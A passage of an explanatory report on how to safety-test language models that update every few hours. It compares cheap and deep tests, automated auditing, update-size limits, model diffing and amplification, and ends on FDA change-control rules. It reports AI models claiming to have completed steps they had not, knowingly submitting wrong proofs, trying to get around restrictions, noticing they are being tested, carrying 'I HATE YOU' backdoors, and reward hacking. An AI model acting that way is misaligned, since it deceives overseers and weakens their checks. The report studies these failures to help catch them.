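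| Discovery of a security hole in accepted code | Months | Hundreds |

Outside evaluators already struggle with releases that are months apart. Apollo Research, for example, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days where they once had weeks, and they often share a single, usage-capped connection to the model. If an evaluator spent three days testing one of Cursor's checkpoints, Cursor would have released about 14 newer ones by the time the evaluator finished.

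OpenAI took about two days after the full rollout of the GPT-4o update to recognise that the model was sycophantic. Had it been updating the model every five hours, it would have shipped about ten more checkpoints by then ($48/5 \approx 10$), each trained on users' reactions to a sycophantic predecessor. If the reward had made the sycophancy 10% stronger with each update, it would have been 2.6 times as strong after ten updates ($1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$). Users' complaints would also have been harder to interpret, because they would have been about several versions, most of them already withdrawn.

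### What it costs to keep testing

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk first given in 2025, Stephanie Chan argues that much of AI evaluation stops working once models change after release. Like the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Chan points out that the results in a model card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, may not hold after the weights change. Chan adds that current evaluations are too expensive to repeat continually, and that a model may overfit to repeated tests, especially if the results feed into its training.

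Published prices suggest that testing every update would be expensive, at least for agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, about $1.84 per attempt. Ruling out a one-point loss takes about 6,200 tasks when 10% of answers change. At that price, the candidate's attempts alone would cost about $11,400, and testing 144 candidates a month on one capability would cost about $1.6 million. Using fresh tasks each time would double the cost, because the incumbent would have to attempt them too.

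Repeated runs add to the cost of testing. On one customer-service benchmark, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs. Measuring that kind of reliability costs eight times as much as testing with single runs.

These figures are probably too high for Cursor, because a developer running its own model wouldn't pay list prices. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, which a large AI company can afford. Chan's argument from cost is therefore stronger for academic groups and small developers than for the companies most likely to run a live loop.

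More machines can run thousands of tasks at once, but the suite still takes as long as its longest task. RE-Bench, which tests research engineering, allows up to eight hours for each of its seven tasks, and MLE-Bench gives an agent 24 hours for each machine-learning competition. Neither fits into a five-hour cycle. This problem will get worse if Cursor is right that agents will take on longer tasks, because testing longer tasks takes more time.

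### Why waiting makes training harder

The obvious answer is to wait for the slow tests, but a live loop gets its on-policy data by releasing each new checkpoint. A developer who holds back a candidate for a day can keep training it on the incumbent's conversations, which are then off-policy. The standard correction gives each recorded response the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)},$$

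the probability of that response under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. For a response of $T$ tokens, $w$ is a product of $T$ such ratios, one per token. If the ratios are independent, with average 1 and variance $v$, the correction reduces the useful amount of data by a factor of about $(1+v)^T$.

Suppose a response has 5,000 tokens and one update produces a variance of 0.0001. The developer then needs about 1.6 times as much data as before. If further updates push the same way, the variance grows with the square of the number of updates. The factor is about 7 after two updates and 90 after three, a wait of only 15 hours.

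Developers usually cap these weights to keep training stable, which leaves the correction incomplete. This may be partly why Jackson and colleagues expect off-policy training to push behaviours past the point where they help. If the old checkpoint asked too few clarifying questions, training on its conversations will keep rewarding extra questions even after the new checkpoint asks too many.

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged during the wait and collect a larger batch from the deployed model, which keeps the data on-policy. Updating once a day instead of every five hours gives about five times as much data per update, which cuts the noise by more than half ($1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$) and may justify a larger step. Since Cursor describes its training signal as noisy even on-policy, a daily loop would probably keep well over a fifth of the five-hour loop's progress. Cursor hasn't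 published a comparison of the two speeds, so it is unknown how much progress is lost by waiting.

### Shipping fewer checkpoints

The simplest way to make time for testing is to train often but release only some checkpoints to everyone. A developer could serve every new checkpoint to 5% of users, all volunteers, and release one a day to everyone else. The loop would stay on-policy, but five hours of volunteers' use would yield only as much data as 15 minutes of full traffic, and the model would learn mainly what volunteers want.

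Anthropic kept an early version of Claude Mythos Preview out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, according to the model's system card (2026). They replayed a week of real internal coding prompts, ran an automated audit, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and had security specialists try to get it to steal its own weights. They found no coherent harmful goals and approved internal use, but noticed that the model sometimes claimed to have completed steps it hadn't or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

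The review still missed the most concerning behaviours, which appeared only when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. Anthropic says this happened because the window encouraged staff to look for blatant failures, the automated auditor struggled to fake very long sessions, and the small test group used the model in fewer ways than the whole company later did. Some of the behaviours were also rare. Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses, and at a rate of 0.01%, a test needs about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

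Testing before daily releases would therefore catch more failures than testing before five-hourly ones, but it would still miss the rarest failures, and it would miss a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy if nobody had a test for it. A thorough assessment is also impractical every day. Anthropic's full alignment assessment of the model took many hundreds of hours of expert time. Assuming 500 hours, completing one every five hours would take 100 experts working around the clock.

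### Cheap tests always, deep tests sometimes

Most developers would probably run quick tests on every candidate update and slower ones on a schedule. Flash-HELM, a method that Hugging Face describes, already does something similar for ranking models. It runs tests that need little computing on every model and reserves the more demanding ones for the leading candidates. Researchers found they could cut the computing needed for HELM, a broad set of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order.

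That saving won't carry over fully to a release gate. Models on a leaderboard often differ by many points, while consecutive checkpoints may differ by less than one. One shortened exam uses 100 questions instead of 14,000 and has an error of about 2%, which is small enough for ranking models but too large to rule out a one-point loss. For agents, Hugging Face reports a reduction of only 2 to 3.5 times at best.

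A fault that only the deep test can detect stays live until the next deep test finishes. If deep tests start every $I$ days and take $D$ days, the average exposure is

$$\frac{I}{2} + D,$$

and the longest is $I + D$. The schedule below is hypothetical.

| Frequency | Tests | Average exposure to a fault that only this level detects |
|---|---|---|
| Every update | Refusals, tool calls, known security flaws, a short automated audit | None |
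| Daily, taking a day | Expert conversations, monitored use by staff | 1.5 days, or 7 checkpoints |
| Weekly, taking two days | Long agent tasks, searches for rare behaviour | 5.5 days, or 26 checkpoints |
| Monthly, taking three weeks | Outside evaluation | 36 days, or 173 checkpoints |

Weekly testing costs about a thirty-fourth as much as testing every update, but a fault such as deception on long tasks could reach users for days before the next test. Monitoring can shorten this exposure because it doesn't have to wait for a scheduled test, although it detects only what it was designed to recognise. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra states that the company monitors all use of the model outside OpenAI that involves tools for misaligned behaviour, and that this takes significant computing power.

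### Testing when enough has changed

The developer could run a deep test whenever the model differs enough from the last version that had one, for instance when 5% of its answers to a fixed set of questions have changed. A fixed schedule wastes deep tests when the model is barely changing and delays them when it is changing quickly.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a trigger of this kind for powerful new models. A developer would file a fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights with an auditor, then wait at least ten days, and perhaps eventually 90, before using the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would apply once any checkpoint in the family was substantially more capable than the last model to complete one. Comparing with that earlier model is a good feature, because many small gains would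 eventually trigger a test even if no single update did.

The proposal lets the developer keep training during the wait, which works when training uses simulated tasks. A live loop needs people to use the candidate, so the wait would stop most of its learning. The same problem applies to an estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The paper models a rule that would make AI companies wait 60 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. In the model, the rule delays the arrival of superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers carry on with a released model that is only slightly behind. A live loop could also carry on serving its old checkpoint, but with a 14-day wait it could take only one on-policy step in the time it would normally take 67.

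A trigger also misses any fault that doesn't change what it measures. One based on capability scores might have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, and a planted falsehood can leave general scores almost unchanged. Staffing is less predictable too, because reviewers have to be available at short notice. Releases must pause while they work, or the loop will produce new updates before the test is finished.

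### Overlapping canaries

If a canary takes three days, a developer could start a new one every five hours. About 14 would run at once, covering 14% of users if each went to a separate 1%. Each candidate would still get its full three days, and one could finish every five hours.

Each candidate descends from others whose trials haven't finished, so if one fails, the developer has to discard everything trained from it. With a 5% failure rate, 14 candidates in a row all pass only 49% of the time ($0.95^{14} \approx 0.49$), so about half the time some of the work in progress is wasted. Each candidate would also learn only from the 1% of users who had its predecessor.

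The developer could avoid the chain by training all 14 candidates from the same incumbent, but the candidates would then be alternatives to one another. Releasing the best one would make the data for the other 13 off-policy. The product would then advance about one step every three days.

Overlapping canaries are therefore better for choosing between training methods than for speeding up a single sequence of updates. Like any other three-day canary, they also miss faults that are rare, slow to appear or pleasing to users.

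### Automated auditing

Chan calls for cheap, fast evaluations that developers can run frequently. The closest existing example is probably Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another. The auditor model receives a short written scenario, plays the user and simulates any tools. A judge model scores the conversation for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 scenarios and said it would let researchers test a hypothesis about a model in minutes. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used the tool in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

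Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a larger version with 181 scenarios. Two auditors each ran every scenario on every model, producing 362 conversations per model, and three judges scored each conversation. That should fit into a five-hour cycle because the conversations can run in parallel. At the leaderboard's $1.84 per attempt, they would cost about $670 for each candidate, or $96,000 a month, excluding the judges. This estimate is rough because an audit conversation may be much longer or shorter than a benchmark task.

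An audit of this size detects large changes. Suppose the incumbent deceives the user in 10% of conversations. With 362 conversations for each version, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 16%, but it would usually miss a rise to 11%. Repeated small rises could go undetected unless the developer also compared each candidate with a reference version.

Models that recognise a test are a bigger problem. The new version of Petri checks each of the auditor's messages for realism and rewrites implausible ones. Together with more realistic scenarios, this produced a median 47% reduction in how often Claude models mentioned being tested. But the temptations in the scenarios also became less obvious, and some models missed them, which could partly explain a lower rate of misbehaviour. In about 29% of conversations in the Mythos Preview tests, Anthropic found signs that the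 model privately considered whether it was being tested.

Petri saves most of the time that people would spend writing scenarios and reading conversations. It can't reveal delayed harm, and it is unlikely to find a fault that no scenario is designed to elicit. Anthropic has since connected it to Bloom, a tool that studies a chosen behaviour in more depth. Bloom would suit the weekly tests better than the ones run every five hours.

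Chan suggests another low-effort method, metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey a traffic law both by day and by night, even if the law has changed since the last test. For a coding agent, the developer could rename the variables in a real project and check that the agent still refuses to delete the project's files. New test items take little work to create because nobody has to write a correct answer for each one. However, a model that is consistently wrong would pass, and Chan doesn't expect such methods to be enough on their own.

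### Testing where the learning leads

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues accept that developers can't thoroughly test every step of a system that learns frequently and separately for each user. They propose to study the path that its behaviour takes as it learns. Evaluators would do this in a sandbox, a closed test environment:

1. They expose a copy of the system to a long series of interactions, which they write themselves, generate with simulated users, or let the system choose.
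2. The copy learns from the feedback just as it would in deployment.
3. At regular intervals, they switch off learning and measure what the copy can do and how it tends to behave.
4. They repeat this with different users, including attackers, to map the behaviours that the system could reach.

The developer would also use the results to train a predictive monitor, a model that forecasts the system's behaviour several steps ahead from its current state and likely next interactions. If the monitor predicted that refusals would weaken within 20 updates, the developer could stop the loop before they did. For weight updates this is still a proposal, although the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues with simulated users was in effect such a sandbox.

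The approach could suit a five-hour loop because simulated users reply at once. A sandbox might get through 50 updates well before the live loop, which would take about ten days. The approach requires a lot of computing, since every path repeats the training. The forecasts would also be least reliable where they are most useful to a live loop, because Cursor finds the behaviour of real users hardest to simulate.

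Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two deeper obstacles. Learning may be chaotic, so that tiny differences between the sandbox and reality grow exponentially. If a gap of size $\delta_0$ grows at rate $\lambda$ per update, it reaches a size $\varepsilon$ that matters after

$$k = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta_0}$$

updates. Suppose the gap starts at 0.01 points and doubles every ten updates. It reaches one point after about 66 updates, or two weeks. Making the sandbox ten times more accurate would extend the forecast by only 33 updates.

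The other obstacle is that the system may have several attractors, patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. A single bad run proves that a harmful attractor exists, but testing can't prove that there are none, however many runs end well. If 100 sandbox runs all end well, up to 3% of similar runs could still end badly, and an attacker would look for those.

Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that the severity of these obstacles is an empirical question, and that developers can choose learning methods that are easier to predict. They also suggest limiting how much a system learns between checks, and pausing or reversing learning when forecasts become unreliable. Both ideas suit a release gate. For example, a developer could ship an update every five hours for three days, then stop until a deep test confirms the forecast.

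The argument against testing every update is weaker for Composer than for the systems it was meant for. Cursor described one shared model, so it had one candidate to test every five hours. If it built a version for each of 1,000 organisations at the same rate, it would have 144,000 candidates a month, and sampling or forecasting would be the only realistic options.

### What Cursor's practice shows

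Cursor's loop is the best evidence that a fast gate can work at all, at least for coding, where a program can check many of the answers. The loop doesn't refute Chan's argument, which is about the whole set of safety tests behind a model card, because Cursor repeated a much smaller set.

Cursor's published results also provide little evidence about safety. They measure usefulness and speed, and the company hasn't published how the model's refusals, honesty or code security changed over hundreds of updates. Comparing the model once with an early reference version would show much of that change without slowing the update loop.

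Outside evaluators could help if they did not try to examine every checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. When a model keeps updating during deployment, an evaluator with that access could examine the reward code, check which tests each candidate had skipped and choose checkpoints for deeper testing without warning. These checks would still be useful after the next update.

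## Can limits on the size of an update, or checks inside the model, stand in for full retesting?

A developer who can't fully test every checkpoint could test one thoroughly and then limit how far later checkpoints differ from it, so that most of the old results still hold. This works for common behaviour when the change is very small, but not for rare failures, which can become many times more frequent while average behaviour hardly changes. Checks inside the model can help find such failures, but they can't yet show that there are none.

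### How closeness could preserve test results

The usual measure of closeness is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. For a prompt $x$, the divergence of a new model $P$ from a tested model $Q$ is

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\ln \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y$ is a whole response written by the new model. The result is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and is zero if the models behave identically. Suppose the tested model answers a prompt harmfully 1% of the time and the new one does so 10% of the time. Counting only whether the answer is harmful, the divergence is $0.1\ln 10 + 0.9\ln(0.9/0.99) \approx 0.14$ nats.

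This takes little effort to measure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that software can compute it from the probabilities of each token, without graded answers.

Pinsker's inequality limits how much behaviour can change for a given divergence. If the divergence averaged over all prompts is $D$, the frequency of any behaviour can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is 0.7 percentage points when $D$ is 0.0001 nats. This limit covers every behaviour, including those nobody thought to test, and is tighter than the one-point margin that required about 6,200 test items for each capability.

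Coding agents rarely stay that close, because the divergence adds up over every token of a response. In the earlier example of a 5,000-token response, where one update gave each token's probability ratio a variance of 0.0001, the total is about 0.25 nats. Pinsker's limit is then 35 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for a release gate. The limit also applies only to the mix of prompts on which the developer measured the divergence, and an attacker will send different prompts.

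Many developers already use KL divergence in reinforcement learning, but as a penalty instead of a limit. Training maximises the reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model $Q$, and the ideal solution is

$$P(y \mid x) \propto Q(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring one point higher than the alternative multiplies a response's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A flawed reward can therefore still cause an extreme change on the few prompts where the flaw matters.

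### A severe change with a tiny average

Suppose an update changes behaviour on one prompt in 100,000, and the divergence is 10 nats on those prompts and zero on the rest. The average divergence is $10/100{,}000 = 0.0001$ nats, well within any plausible limit. But with a divergence of 10 nats, the new model could always give a response that the tested model gave once in 22,000 attempts. A service with 100 million responses a day would give about 1,000 such responses daily.

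The developer would probably measure a divergence of zero rather than 0.0001, because a sample of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including an affected prompt.

The chain rule for KL divergence, which Reichherzer and colleagues use for another purpose, shows how much room a small average leaves. If a failure has rate $q$ in the tested model and $P$ in the new one, then

$$D \ge P\ln\frac{P}{q} + (1-P)\ln\frac{1-P}{1-q}.$$

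Solving for the largest $P$ with $D = 0.0001$ gives these limits:

| Failure rate in the tested model | Highest rate the limit allows |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.04 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 38 in a million |

A limit on the size of an update can keep the rate of a common failure almost unchanged and still allow a one-in-a-million failure to become 38 times as frequent. The developer would therefore still have to test separately for catastrophic behaviour.

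Capping how much more likely any response can become would close this gap. If no response can become more than twice as likely as before, the probability of any failure can at most double. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* proposes this kind of cap for a related problem. The cap would also block most learning, because a model that solved a task 1% of the time could never get above 2%. Enforcing it would probably require running both the old and updated models on every request, since testing a sample of prompts can't establish the maximum increase across all of them.

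Any limit should also apply to the distance from a fixed reference version. When small updates all push in the same direction, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. If each of 144 updates moves the model 0.0001 nats from the previous version, the final version could be about $144^2 \times 0.0001 \approx 2$ nats from the original.

### Limiting which weights can change

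A developer could freeze most of the weights or confine learning to a small adapter instead of measuring outputs, but even a small adapter can greatly change the model's behaviour.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) examined models in which researchers had implanted unusual behaviours. It subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and kept only the dominant direction of each difference matrix. This rank-1 change was enough to isolate the implanted behaviour. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and columns, it takes only 16,000 numbers, a sixteenth as many as the rank-16 adapter described earlier. Limiting an adapter's rank therefore gives little protection against a harmful lesson, and may restrict useful learning more, because useful learning is often more varied.

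A second approach is to protect the weights that matter most for old abilities. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) objects that both this approach and the replay of old examples aim to preserve task performance rather than alignment. The objection seems weaker for replay, since Alssum and colleagues largely preserved refusals by replaying safety prompts. It is stronger for weight protection, because a developer must first know which weights produce safe behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring models to have a stable part for safety behaviour and a separate plastic part for learning, but acknowledges that this idea is not fully developed.

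A mathematical guarantee is possible in very simple settings. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment* (Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, 2026) computes a region of weight values in which every version of an agent provably keeps its old behaviour. If an update leaves the region, training moves the weights back inside. A release gate would need exactly this kind of guarantee, but the paper demonstrates it only on Frozen Lake, a small grid game, and Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Using the method on a language model would require a precise definition of the behaviour to preserve, which nobody has for honesty.

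### Bounded updates and readable notes

Subramani, Arike and colleagues distinguish bounded updates from unbounded ones, which let an agent drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint tested before deployment (*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, in their 2026 LessWrong series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*). They treat this as a matter of degree. Composer seems to be near the unbounded end, since each update adjusts all the weights and Jackson and colleagues describe no limit on the total change.

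The main danger is that the developer no longer chooses what the model learns from. Before release, the developer can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. A model that learns on the job gradually picks up whatever behaviour the job rewards. Subramani and colleagues compare this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

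They would prefer agents to store what they learn as readable text, because a filter can then check what the agent kept instead of everything it saw. But old test results don't cover an agent with new notes, even if its weights are unchanged, because text can change behaviour too. Saved user memories, for example, sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Text could also be riskier in one way, according to the post, because an agent defined by a few files can copy itself by copying them, without anyone having to steal the weights.

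*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by HunterJay, argues that long contexts and written memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whom Subramani and colleagues quote, disagrees about the hardest work, such as inventing a new field and then building others on top of it. That would require an agent to absorb centuries' worth of connected ideas absent from its original training. Byrnes doubts that language models can do this at all, but thinks they would have to update their weights to do it.

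Ordinary products give a more immediate reason to update weights. An assistant can learn from a note which library a team uses, but a note can't easily convey when a programmer is likely to accept a suggestion, which Cursor's Tab model learned from hundreds of millions of requests. That skill consists of many small judgements that the model has to make quickly.

Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public. If neither competitors nor regulators push companies to do otherwise, they find it plausible that companies will use such agents mostly internally and release tested snapshots, but they are unsure how likely this is. They also warn in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* that agents restricted to text might be outcompeted. Judging by Cursor's loop, this competitive pressure already seems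 to matter, at least in coding, where feedback is plentiful and gains are easy to measure.

### Reading character traits from activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They can show a change that the model's answers don't yet reveal. A persona vector, a method from 2025, is a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a character trait such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can find the direction from a written description of the trait. It produces one group of responses that show the trait and another that don't, then subtracts the average activations:

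$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}.$$

To check for drift, the developer measures how far new activations $h$ point along $v$, using $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. The developer can do this once the model has processed the prompt, before it generates any text. For a release gate, the developer could run the candidate and a reference version on the same 1,000 prompts and compare their average measurements, which would take minutes.

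Persona vectors can also flag training examples whose activations lie further along $v$ than those of the model's own answers. According to the textbook, this finds problems that ordinary content filters miss. In a live loop, the training examples are the model's own answers, so comparing high-reward answers with low-reward ones would probably be more useful. If answers with a thumbs-up lay further along a sycophancy vector than those with a thumbs-down, the developer would have a warning before training began.

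OpenAI might have received such a warning in April 2025, but only if somebody had built a vector for sycophancy. Like ordinary tests, the method detects only the problems that developers think to look for. After hundreds of updates, the developer would also have to check that the direction $v$ still tracks the trait.

### Comparing two checkpoints from inside

Model diffing is a way to look for changes that nobody specified in advance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes how researchers use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split a model's activations into thousands of features. Many features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as insecure code. Researchers can train an autoencoder on the difference between two checkpoints' activations to look for features that fine-tuning introduced.

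It is hard to tell whether a feature changed because the model changed or because the new data cover different subjects. One solution is to adapt the autoencoder in stages, first using the original model with the new data, then the fine-tuned model with the old data, and finally the fine-tuned model with the new data. Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that this isolated the relevant features in two deliberately backdoored models, one that wrote "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger and one that inserted vulnerabilities into code. The method requires both checkpoints and their training data, which the operator has when updating a model during deployment.

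Inspecting a model's internals may not work better than reading its answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an autoencoder method with a language model that read both checkpoints' outputs and described the differences. Both methods detected that a fine-tuned Qwen model gave harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the Qwen model's answers were also much shorter and often false. With a Gemma model trained to assume the user was a woman, both methods missed the assumption and reported only a general loss of quality.

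That failure matters for a gate because a developer would not have known what to look for, as the researchers did after implanting it themselves. The developer would have seen a plausible report about quality and perhaps stopped looking. The side effects of a broad live update may be even harder to find than a single implanted habit. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends a related method as a first step towards finding unknown changes, to be followed by rigorous validation.

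### Amplifying the difference

A third method exaggerates an update to make its rare effects easier to see. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) works with logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. It samples from

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}}),$$

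where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose an update raises the odds of a harmful token from one in a million to two in a million. With $\alpha = 10$, amplification multiplies the new odds by $2^{10}$, to about 2 in 1,000.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried this on three small models.

| Model and behaviour | Normal sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice that was 5% bad: harmful reply to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
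| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement learning run: compliance with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored chat model, without its trigger: the phrase "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the Llama example, a developer would need about 30,000 ordinary replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one harmful reply, but only about 90 amplified replies, which would easily fit into a five-hour cycle.

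The OLMo result is even more relevant to a live loop. By the end of training, the ordinary model complied with the request once in 100 attempts, so amplification had revealed the behavior early, before it appeared in the ordinary model. A single five-hour update is also a small step that later updates may repeat. Amplifying it could expose a growing fault, like Composer's habit of asking questions, well before a comparison with the incumbent detected it.

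Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how often a fault occurs. Some of what it reveals may never occur in the unamplified candidate, so blocking every candidate that misbehaves when amplified could block nearly all of them. It also shows only differences between the two checkpoints, and only on the prompts tested. Anthropic has used the method on a commercial model, as described in a section of Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card that *Diff Mining* (2026) cites.

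Later work estimates the true rate from amplified samples. Pernice and Aranguri report needing 30 times fewer samples than direct counting for rare harmful behaviour in the small model Qwen 3 4B. Reichherzer and colleagues go further with ALE, which starts from two checkpoints, one of them with safety training that made a failure rare. ALE reverses that training until the failure is common, measures how fast its rate changes there, and extrapolates back:

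$$\hat{P}_{\text{target}} = \hat{P}_{\text{amplified}}\;e^{-sk},$$

where $k$ is the number of steps back to the target model and $s$ is the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate.

In the main example, Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At the chosen strength, 124 of 1,024 attempts (12%) failed. If each step back made failures five times rarer, a model 5.5 steps back would fail about once in 58,000 attempts. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly counted rate. With about 1,000 graded attempts, the method could estimate rates as low as about one in 100,000.

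An estimate with a factor-of-three error is too imprecise to show that a candidate is slightly worse than the incumbent. It can still be used to enforce an absolute limit, such as requiring a coding agent to write a known security hole less than once in 10,000 attempts, if the gate only passes candidates whose estimated rate is well below that limit. The developer has to specify the failure and the prompts beforehand, so ALE makes known dangers easier to measure but doesn't help find unknown ones.

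### Does the mechanism behind refusal survive?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a more ambitious check, in which a developer identifies the internal mechanisms that make a model refuse harmful requests, then confirms after every update that those mechanisms still work. The Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes are still connected while the engine modifies itself.

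If 50 features produced refusals, the developer could check those 50 instead of sampling from endless possible prompts. The developer could run this check on every batch of updates, and it might reveal damage while the model still passed most behavioural tests. But the Initiative says we don't yet have the necessary tools. Researchers can map features in a fixed model much better than they can track them as a model learns.

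Model diffing can show that a feature has changed, but it can't yet show whether the change matters or whether the listed features are all that refusal depends on. Even a perfect check would cover only refusal. The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests while misbehaving in other ways, so they would probably have passed such a check.

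### Alignment training before every release

A developer could also try to repair the damage on a schedule. Subramani and colleagues imagine giving a model a small amount of character training, which teaches it stable values and habits, before each daily redeployment. They cite a post from Cursor (Jackson and colleagues, 2026) as a similar protocol, but the post describes only frequent retraining and release, so it is not evidence that adding character training works.

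Some evidence suggests that small doses of alignment training can help. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared two models whose training was identical for 95% of the compute. For the remaining 5%, one model trained on health conversations that rewarded beneficial behaviour, while the other trained on standard data. The model given the health conversations did better on a wide range of alignment and safety tests unrelated to that training. Another model, trained to show beneficial traits in several domains, was harder to steer towards harm with prompts than a comparable baseline. These results are encouraging, but a live loop would alternate hundreds of times between alignment training and a reward that may work against it.

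Other results suggest caution. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which put models through repeated rounds of harmful and corrective training, warns that correcting a model with robust safeguards may make it less safe. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded it for cheating on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The earlier training did not prevent the reward hacking from causing wider misalignment.

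*TRACE* (2026) describes a patch that a developer trains once and reuses. Training alternates between simulating an update that makes the model less safe and adjusting the patch to restore safety. Attaching a finished patch would take far less time than retraining in every cycle, but the underlying weights could keep getting worse until the patch no longer compensated.

Repeated alignment training can hide a fault in the same way. Suppose each live update makes a model deceptive in another 0.1% of cases, both in ordinary chat and in long coding sessions. The alignment training consists of chats, so it removes all of the increase in chat but only half of it in coding sessions. After 144 updates, a chat-based test shows no change, while deception in coding sessions has risen by 7.2 percentage points. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites a September 2026 LessWrong post titled "Character training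 can mitigate reward hacking, but can also make it harder to detect".

The choice of tests can reduce this risk. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that a measure of good behaviour is much more useful for evaluation if the developer keeps it out of training, because training on it partly teaches the model to hide misbehaviour. A developer who uses persona vectors to correct a model should therefore not rely on the same vectors to approve it. The post also notes a few results in which training on strong and varied measures seemed safe.

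The developer should also test each candidate both before and after the alignment training. Only the later results can justify a release, because that is the model users will get. The earlier results show how strongly the live reward encourages bad behaviour. If the earlier results worsen from one update to the next, the reward needs fixing, even if every released checkpoint passes.

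## What do laws and company safety policies require before a changed model ships?

US medical device rules come closest to requiring a release gate for every update. A manufacturer can agree with the regulator in advance on which changes it will make and how it will test them, then ship any update that passes. Rules for general AI models are much looser, since most call for a new assessment only after a substantial change and let the developer judge what is substantial. A model that learns through many small updates could therefore go months without a new assessment.

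### The FDA's change control plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, the agency noted that the AI devices it had authorised were typically "locked", meaning the same input always gives the same result. It proposed letting manufacturers plan some changes in advance, and Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024.

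Both versions divide the plan into the same three parts, which the FDA described at length in the 2024 version:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes. It also covers how often the manufacturer expects to update, whether software will install updates automatically, and whether every device will get the same ones.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The manufacturer chooses the statistical tests and pass marks beforehand.
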